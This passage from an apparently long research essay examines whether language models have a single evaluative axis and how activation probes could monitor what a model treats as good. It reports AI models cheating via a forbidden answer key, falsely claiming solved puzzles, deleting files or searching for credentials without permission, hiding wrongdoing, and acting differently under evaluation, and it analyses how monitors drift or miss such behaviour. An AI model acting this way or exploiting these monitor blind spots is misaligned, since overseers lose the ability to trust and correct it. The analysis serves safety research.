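exactly. A linear probe trained on these utilities would find the direction (−4, 2, 1), and steering a task along it would make the task seem less harmful and more creative, so the model would choose it more often. The direction would pass tests of both prediction and steering, although the model never calculates U.

This imaginary model would fail a test in which its preferences changed while the tasks stayed the same, because its feature for harm would still mark the same tasks. Gemma's preference vector does follow changes in what the model prefers, so it is better evidence for a scale that produces choices than the utilities from the Center for AI Safety, which come mainly from reports. Comparisons of bundles of experiences suggest that the distances between those utilities are meaningful as well as their order, which is another property of a currency.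 However, each comparison stayed within text, images or audio, so they don't establish that a conversation and a picture share a scale.

Even in animals, a common currency need not be pleasure. Williams cites research in which "liking" and "wanting" depend on different brain networks, and points out that brains probably contain several representations of value, including some that guide attention and habits. The analogy with the brain therefore gives only limited support to the idea that one direction should represent pleasantness, preference and success.

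### What the state would have to do

Williams asks whether models have functional valence, meaning states that do what pleasant and unpleasant states do, whether or not anything feels them. The criteria also help distinguish the properties that a general axis is supposed to combine.

The *thin* criteria concern the state and its causes. The state must have a positive and a negative side, come in degrees, and be active at the time rather than stored. It must also respond systematically to events without anyone having to ask the model about it. Williams thinks the emotion vectors, the happiness utilities and the welfare axis all meet these conditions, but many other kinds of state would too.

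The *thick* criteria concern what the state does:

| Criterion | What the state should do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Make the model seek more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant | Models end conversations they rate poorly, but had no way to prolong good ones |
| Common currency | Put unlike options on a scale that guides choice or learning | The preference vector comes closest |
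| "Mineness" | Belong to the model's own point of view | Claude uses the same emotion vectors for every speaker |
| Cognitive bias | Affect attention, memory and the reading of ambiguous events | None of the three main studies tested this |

States that pass only the thin criteria could be preferences, judgments of value, attributions of feelings to someone, or part of a role. These readings often agree, but they have different implications when a model writes a story about an arsonist who is delighted to watch a warehouse burn. Activation along a direction for judgments of value should be low because the fire is bad, while activation along a direction for attributed feelings should be high because the arsonist is delighted. Activation along a direction for role-play should be high when the model speaks as the arsonist, but not when it reads about one. Activation along a direction for preferences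 should depend on whether the model, or the character it is playing, would choose to continue.

Claude's emotion vectors fit attribution or role-play best. The vectors active when Claude expresses sadness unprompted are also active when a user asks it to play a sad character. The preference vector fits a character's preferences better. A general evaluative axis would have to combine all of these, so the burning warehouse couldn't have a single score on it.

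Williams proposes several experiments that could also test whether there is a single axis. In one, a model with no maze training explores a maze while researchers steer it up the welfare axis after good moves and down after bad ones, with no feedback in the text. If the axis works as a learning signal, the model should improve and keep doing well for a while after the steering stops. In another, researchers steer a model while it interprets ambiguous passages, to see whether it reads them more optimistically or pessimistically. If emotional valence, preference and progress are one axis, the directions for all three should succeed or fail together in these experiments.

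### Emergent misalignment

Some of the most suggestive evidence for a general axis comes from fine-tuning experiments. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned models on narrow tasks such as writing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then behaved badly in many areas unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. A natural explanation is that insecure code lies at the bad end of a general axis, so training a model to write it pushes the model's other behavior in the same direction.

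The persona account explains the same result without an axis. It holds that a model learns to imitate many kinds of author, and that fine-tuning changes how likely it is to imitate each one. Suppose the odds of a malicious author start at 1 to 1,000, and malicious authors leave vulnerabilities in half of their programs, compared with one in 20 for ordinary authors. Each vulnerable program in the fine-tuning data multiplies the odds by 10, so five of them bring the odds to 100 to 1. A malicious author would also give bad advice about money or medicine, so the model would too.

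If the prompts explicitly ask for vulnerable code, both malicious and well-meaning authors will supply it, so the code hardly changes the odds that its author is malicious. Adding such requests to the training data does reduce emergent misalignment, as the character account predicts. But the axis account can also explain this, because writing vulnerable code on request is less bad than writing it unasked. Betley's team also found that when the training data paired insecure code with a trigger, the misalignment appeared only when the trigger was present. The model could be adopting a character when it sees the trigger, but it could also be moving along an axis.

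Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread much more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They increased each of 24 traits, such as spitefulness, cooperation and power-seeking, in up to three models and measured the effect on the other traits. The typical side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended effect.

If models had a single good–bad axis, increasing one good trait should raise other good traits and lower bad ones. Some results contradict this. Training on virtue ethics made models more spiteful, and training on cooperation made them more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. These effects went in the same direction in all three models, though each kind of training was run only once per model. The traits formed three clusters, which together accounted for about half of the variance.

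The side effects also depended on the training method. The side effects of copying examples correlated at 0.71 with those of the same method in other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning in the same model. Hunter and colleagues think this is a problem for the strong form of the persona account, and it is equally a problem for the idea of a single axis. Some changes occurred whichever trait they trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, these changes moved the model back towards its base version, so part of what looks like bad behaviour spreading may be the loss of earlier training as an assistant.

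Training on one task can also change a narrower trait, such as selfishness, in other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The model became more selfish in other games and on a questionnaire about narcissism. A shared representation of self-interest is enough to explain these changes.

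*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* suggests another mechanism, in which even minimal rewards have broad effects by recruiting the existing welfare axis. This mechanism makes insecure code a puzzle for the one-axis view. Training treats the insecure code as the right answer, so it should move the code towards the success end of the axis. If that end also represents moral goodness, the model should come to treat insecure code as good. This could invert the model's values, which is different from moving the whole model towards the bad end. Emergent misalignment may therefore change what a model ranks as good without showing whether the model has one axis or several.

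### Three possible structures

The evidence so far leaves three main possibilities. A model could have a single axis that every kind of evaluation uses. It could have a family of directions that share a common part and differ in the rest. Or it could have separate directions whose projections correlate only because people tend to write about good things together. The three make different predictions:

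| Test | One axis | Overlapping family | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between properties, at the same layer | About as high as between two measurements of one property | Above chance but lower than that | Close to chance |
| Correlation of projections when the properties vary independently | Stays high | Falls, but not to zero | Falls to about zero |
| Steering along one direction | Moves all the projections at once | Moves the others in proportion to their cosines | Moves the others only in later layers, if at all |
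| Training one bad trait | All bad traits rise | Related traits rise most | Side effects follow associations in human text |

Current evidence best fits a family of overlapping axes. The opinion, valence and truth axes in Qwen2.5-14B are too similar to be separate. The reward axis and emotional valence, however, are too different to be a single axis. The one-way influence of morality on grammar also fits partial overlap. Human associations explain only part of how traits spread. Hunter and colleagues found that correlations between traits in people predicted side effects in models at about 0.32, roughly half of what they considered predictable.

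A family of overlapping directions is also the easiest of the three to fit to the evidence, because almost any moderate cosine counts as support, so a useful version has to specify how much the directions overlap. The formula for correlated rating scales applies here too. If k directions all have a cosine of c with one another, the best single line captures (1 + (k − 1) c) / k of their total squared length. For five directions, the line would capture 76 percent if c were 0.7, 44 percent if c were 0.3, and 22 percent if c were 0.02, barely more than the 20 percent for five directions at right angles. Researchers could calculate this share by finding directions for sentiment, emotional valence, agreement, progress and preference at the same layer of one model, using texts in which the five properties vary independently.

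## Using such an axis to monitor what a model treats as desirable

A monitor requires a direction along which activations reliably move when a model treats an outcome as good, but sentiment, preference and progress don't have to share one axis. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their value axis could measure a model's goals or preferences. Gilg and colleagues think probes trained on choices could efficiently measure how models value tasks and outcomes, to the extent that they generalise.

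### What the monitor would read

Suppose that a company wants to know whether its coding assistant treats the loss of a customer's backups as a good outcome. The company writes two messages that differ only in what a clean-up script deletes, the backups or some temporary files. It runs the model on each message and takes the activation at the last token before the reply, as Jiang and colleagues did for real prompts. By that token the model has processed the whole message but hasn't written anything. The company projects both activations onto its chosen direction and calculates

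score = (projection for the backups − projection for the temporary files) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of such differences between pairs of harmless outcomes. The subtraction cancels most of what the topic and format contribute.

A well-behaved assistant should score below zero. A score of +3 would mean that the lost backups project above the lost temporary files by more than almost any two harmless outcomes differ. If the direction tracks evaluation, the model treats losing the backups as desirable in this context. This wouldn't show that the model will delete anything, since models can prefer one outcome to another without working harder for it.

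A monitor for live conversations has to compare each one with a calibration set, a large sample of ordinary conversations, because live conversations don't come in matched pairs. It has to raise an alarm when a conversation's projection onto the axis is unusually high or low compared with that sample.

The main argument for such a monitor, which Jiang and colleagues also make, is that it doesn't require trusting the model's own reports. Developers can train a model to deny or claim preferences, and a model with bad goals might have reasons to hide them. Projecting an activation onto the axis also takes very little computation. In Gemma-3-27B, it takes 5,376 multiplications per token, while running the model takes roughly 27 billion. But only people with access to the model's activations can run the monitor, which for most commercial models means the developer.

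### Readings on real prompts

Jiang and colleagues projected real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, onto the value axis. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each prompt by whether it was politically sensitive, whether it was open-ended, and whether it asked the model to extract information from a supplied text. In Qwen3-8B, extraction tasks made up 33 percent of prompts in the highest quarter of projections and none in the lowest quarter. Open-ended prompts made up 54 percent of the highest quarter and 72 percent of the lowest. Politically sensitive prompts were also rarest at the high end.

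The base version of the model showed none of these trends, so they come from its later training as an assistant. The low readings on questions about Taiwan's status could therefore reflect learned caution about answering, so they are poor evidence that the model treats any outcome as bad.

A second trial used a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Tim Hua and colleagues had trained to behave differently when it detects a test. They fine-tuned it on invented documents describing "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI systems, and trained it to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) to its code only during evaluations. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for the original Nemotron and measured where coding prompts fell on it just before the reply. In the evaluation prompts, the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs but the user's message was an ordinary question.

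In the original model, evaluation and deployment prompts had almost the same projections. In the fine-tuned model, evaluation prompts projected higher, by about 0.7 standard deviations at layer 26. Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may associate evaluation with expected reward, or evaluation tasks may have a clearer standard of success, since the model has learned to include type hints. Familiarity could also contribute, because the fine-tuned model had been trained on many documents about Wood Labs and the original on none.

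A gap of 0.7 is noticeable on average but not very useful for classifying single prompts. If the projections follow bell curves of equal width, a random evaluation prompt projects above a random deployment prompt 69 percent of the time. With a threshold that only 1 percent of deployment prompts exceed, the share of evaluation prompts above it would be

Φ(0.7 − 2.33) = 5 percent

The gap also affects calibration. If a company set the monitor's threshold so that 1 percent of harmless test prompts exceeded it, only about 0.1 percent of harmless deployment prompts would. Harmful cases would probably score lower in deployment too, so the monitor would miss more of them than in testing.

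### Frustration as an early warning

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose monitoring a model's welfare-like states, such as frustration, because these may precede misbehaviour and make it more likely. They tested the idea on Gemma-3-27B with 72 scenarios. The model's answers received either up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, and the model then had an opportunity to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle.

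The model misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after seven rejections and in 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the extra misbehaviour was opening the answer key. Probe readings for frustration and desperation, taken on the reply just before the opportunity to misbehave, predicted misbehaviour even after adjusting for the number of rejections. Each standard deviation increase in the reading multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3 (e^0.27), which would raise a 49 percent chance to 56 percent.

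This would be only a weak warning of misbehaviour in any single conversation. The most encouraging result is that another model's rating of how frustrated the replies sounded didn't predict misbehaviour, so the activations contained information about what the model was going to do that the rating didn't. The researchers had trained the probes on separate stories about setbacks, with no examples of misbehaviour.

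It is less clear that frustration causes the rule-breaking. Steering towards desperation slightly lowered the rate of misbehaviour, by about as much as steering in a random direction, although the steering was weak. A monitor can work without a causal link, as a barometer does, but its predictions may then fail in new circumstances. Rejection had no effect in a separate test of correcting arithmetic errors.

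### Probes in system cards

Anthropic already uses related methods to monitor transcripts from reinforcement learning, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor tracks sparse autoencoder features for a list of concerns that includes deception, reward hacking and distress. It flags a transcript if any feature's highest activation in it is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based system then groups the flagged transcripts and discards groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff review the most worrying groups by hand.

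In one flagged episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. As the model considered this workaround, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing became active. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic worried that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally binding. This comes close to monitoring what a model treats as bad, but it uses a narrow feature rather than a general axis.

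If a monitor scores each transcript by its highest activation, longer transcripts are more likely to trigger an alarm. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, a transcript of 100 tokens will trigger an alarm 1 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens will do so 63 percent of the time. The calibration set therefore needs transcripts of similar length to those being monitored.

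The same card describes how Anthropic used emotion vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut real coding sessions off just before a destructive action and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Even without steering, destructive actions tended to follow higher activation of positive emotions and lower activation of negative ones.

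Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once and negative ones make it stop and think. A monitor can't treat low valence as a general danger sign, because frustration came before more rule-breaking in Gemma but before fewer destructive actions in Claude. According to the trade publication CMOtech, Anthropic has suggested that spikes in patterns linked to panic or desperation could give early warning of unsafe behaviour, but a monitor that tracked only those spikes might miss a calm model deleting a database.

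Even a feature for wrongdoing can be ambiguous. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it didn't have permission to use. Strongly amplifying its "unsafe and risky code" feature made it refuse to continue, but in some other settings, moderate amplification made misaligned actions more common. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the idea of the action and a negative judgment of it, so high activation could precede either the act or a refusal.

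Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on the activation of emotion-related features. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal representations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. A model can cause harm while representing the harm as bad if it gives more weight to finishing the task. A monitor that flags only harmful outcomes that score as desirable would miss such cases.

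### Confidence, tone and other characters

A high projection may be unrelated to how desirable an outcome is. The value axis is a poor choice for the backup example because, according to Jiang and colleagues, it tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing. A score of +3 could reflect only confidence about how to delete backups. The preference vector, or the "boundary axis" from the hidden-rule games, would be a better choice.

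Valence probes are also an unreliable guide to preference. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, cites figures from the Mythos Preview card on tasks that Claude models like. Across models, preference correlated with arousal probes at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence probes at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the probes track engagement more than positive feeling. A monitor built on valence could therefore miss much of what these models prefer to do.

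Peiris also describes an episode in which Mythos Preview attempted an impossible proof. Activation along the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Activation along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented the finished proof, which was wrong. Peiris thinks this would be anomalous if the vectors represented functional emotions, and that they instead reflect the situation, in this case an agent presenting completed work. But people also feel satisfied with proofs whose mistakes they haven't noticed, so the episode doesn't clearly favour either account. On both accounts, the activations follow how the attempt seems to be going, so they would not reveal the error.

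Tone is easier to control. The company can describe the lost backups in both cheerful and grim words and check whether the score stays the same. It can also train a second probe on a text encoder, as Gilg and colleagues did, to see how much of the score the wording alone predicts.

Separating the model's evaluation from another character's is harder. In one of Jhaveri and colleagues' settings, the user was in crisis but never rejected the model's answers. The desperation probe's reading rose more there than in any setting with rejection, so an alarm meant to detect the model's desperation would have responded most strongly when the user was the desperate one. Anthropic discards transcripts about fiction, which addresses part of this problem but relies on a second model to identify them.

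A single direction also can't register anything at right angles to it. Peiris applies this point to episodes where Mythos Preview covered up wrongdoing, for example by widening a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. For these episodes, the card reports sparse autoencoder features for concealment and written descriptions of the activations, but no emotion probes. If the emotion probe readings don't change while the concealment features are active, an emotion-based monitor would miss some of the behaviour that matters most. Anthropic could check whether this happens in the episodes it has already recorded.

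### Drift over a conversation

A direction can also change its meaning while the monitor is running. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction for factual answers in Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model each question with both possible answers, yes and no, and calculated

margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

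A positive margin means that true answers project higher overall. The margin became negative after a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation continued with a few reversed answers. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

The original direction might have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples included, so that it would distinguish true answers under both sets of instructions. By the end of two replayed conversations, the margin had still reversed for questions about the topic being discussed. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

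For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. The problem would therefore be easy to overlook, because an operator who checked the monitor with standard questions during the conversation would find that it still worked.

The shifts seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so they may be a bigger problem in more capable models.

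These experiments concerned factual and ethical answers, not a general evaluative axis, but the preference vector also changes with the persona. That is appropriate if the monitor is supposed to detect what the current character favours. It becomes a problem when a developer tests a model once, in short conversations with the default assistant, and assumes that the same threshold will work everywhere. Developers can partly address this by copying the conversation at intervals and testing the monitor on the copy, with matched outcomes related to the current topic. However, Lampinen and colleagues caution that asking a question may itself shift the representations.

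### Models that sincerely favour a bad outcome

Many deception probes test for a conflict between a model's output and what it represents as true or good. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model which sincerely regards its harmful behaviour as good may have no such conflict to detect. An evaluative monitor could in principle catch such a model, because it looks for high scores on harmful outcomes, whether or not the model is hiding anything. However, someone other than the model has to decide which outcomes are harmful, and a monitor that looks only for signs of guilt or distress will miss a sincere model. Optimising a model against any monitor can also make the monitor's readings less trustworthy.

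### Base rates

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that a model seriously favours a harmful outcome in 100 conversations out of a million, and that the monitor catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 95 real alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 percent

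A 99th-percentile threshold, like the one Anthropic uses for each feature, produces about 10,000 false alarms by design. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take nearly 1,700 hours.

| Harmful cases per million | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

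The last row is a reason to use such monitors during training, where shortcuts and rule-breaking may be much more common than in ordinary use. Running a second monitor with the same error rates on only the flagged conversations would also help, leaving about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms. This assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both read overlapping evaluative directions. A human reviewer, or a model that reads the transcript, would probably be a better second check.

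The assumed accuracy is also far higher than any in the trials. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95 percent of cases with 1 percent false alarms requires their means to be about 4 standard deviations apart (2.33 + 1.64). Evaluation and deployment prompts differed by 0.7 standard deviations. Even with a difference of 1.9, as between true and false statements on Gemma's preference probe, a monitor would catch only about a third of cases at that false-alarm rate.

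### What validation would require

Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests for claims about a model's functional welfare, all of which would be useful for a monitor. First, several independent measures should move together. Second, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Third, if training appears to improve the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. This rules out the possibility that the trained model only writes more calmly and then responds to its own calm text.

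Gemma only partly passed the first test. Rejection moved ratings of the model's text, its self-reports, the emotion probes and a version of the welfare axis towards distress, but which setting was worst depended on the measure. The researchers think this reflects several related states rather than one. The second test also succeeded only in part, because the probes predicted rule-breaking but the effects of rejection didn't carry over to arithmetic.

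On the third test, when given identical histories, every fine-tuned version had lower frustration and desperation readings than the original and misbehaved less. One version, trained on neutrally worded solutions to maths problems, misbehaved 16 percentage points less often. Most of this improvement also appeared after neutral replies, so little of it came from a change in how the model handles rejection.

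Researchers also need to check that a model can still notice its own mistakes. In one of the other versions, training Gemma towards a joyful persona reduced the frustration that rejection caused, but the model then caught only 24.5 percent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 percent before. A monitor that measured only distress would have recorded an improvement. Jhaveri and colleagues also recommend testing models after histories of success and failure, because a fresh conversation covers only one state.

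The most direct way to validate the monitor would be to train a model to favour a known harmful outcome and check whether the monitor detects it. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, testing whether misaligned training raises the value a model assigns to misaligned actions. The closest existing result is discouraging, because the assistant's preference probe failed on the Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues had fine-tuned to be sadistic. Fitting a new probe to such a model requires it to choose honestly between tasks, which a developer can't assume if they suspect the model of hiding its preferences.
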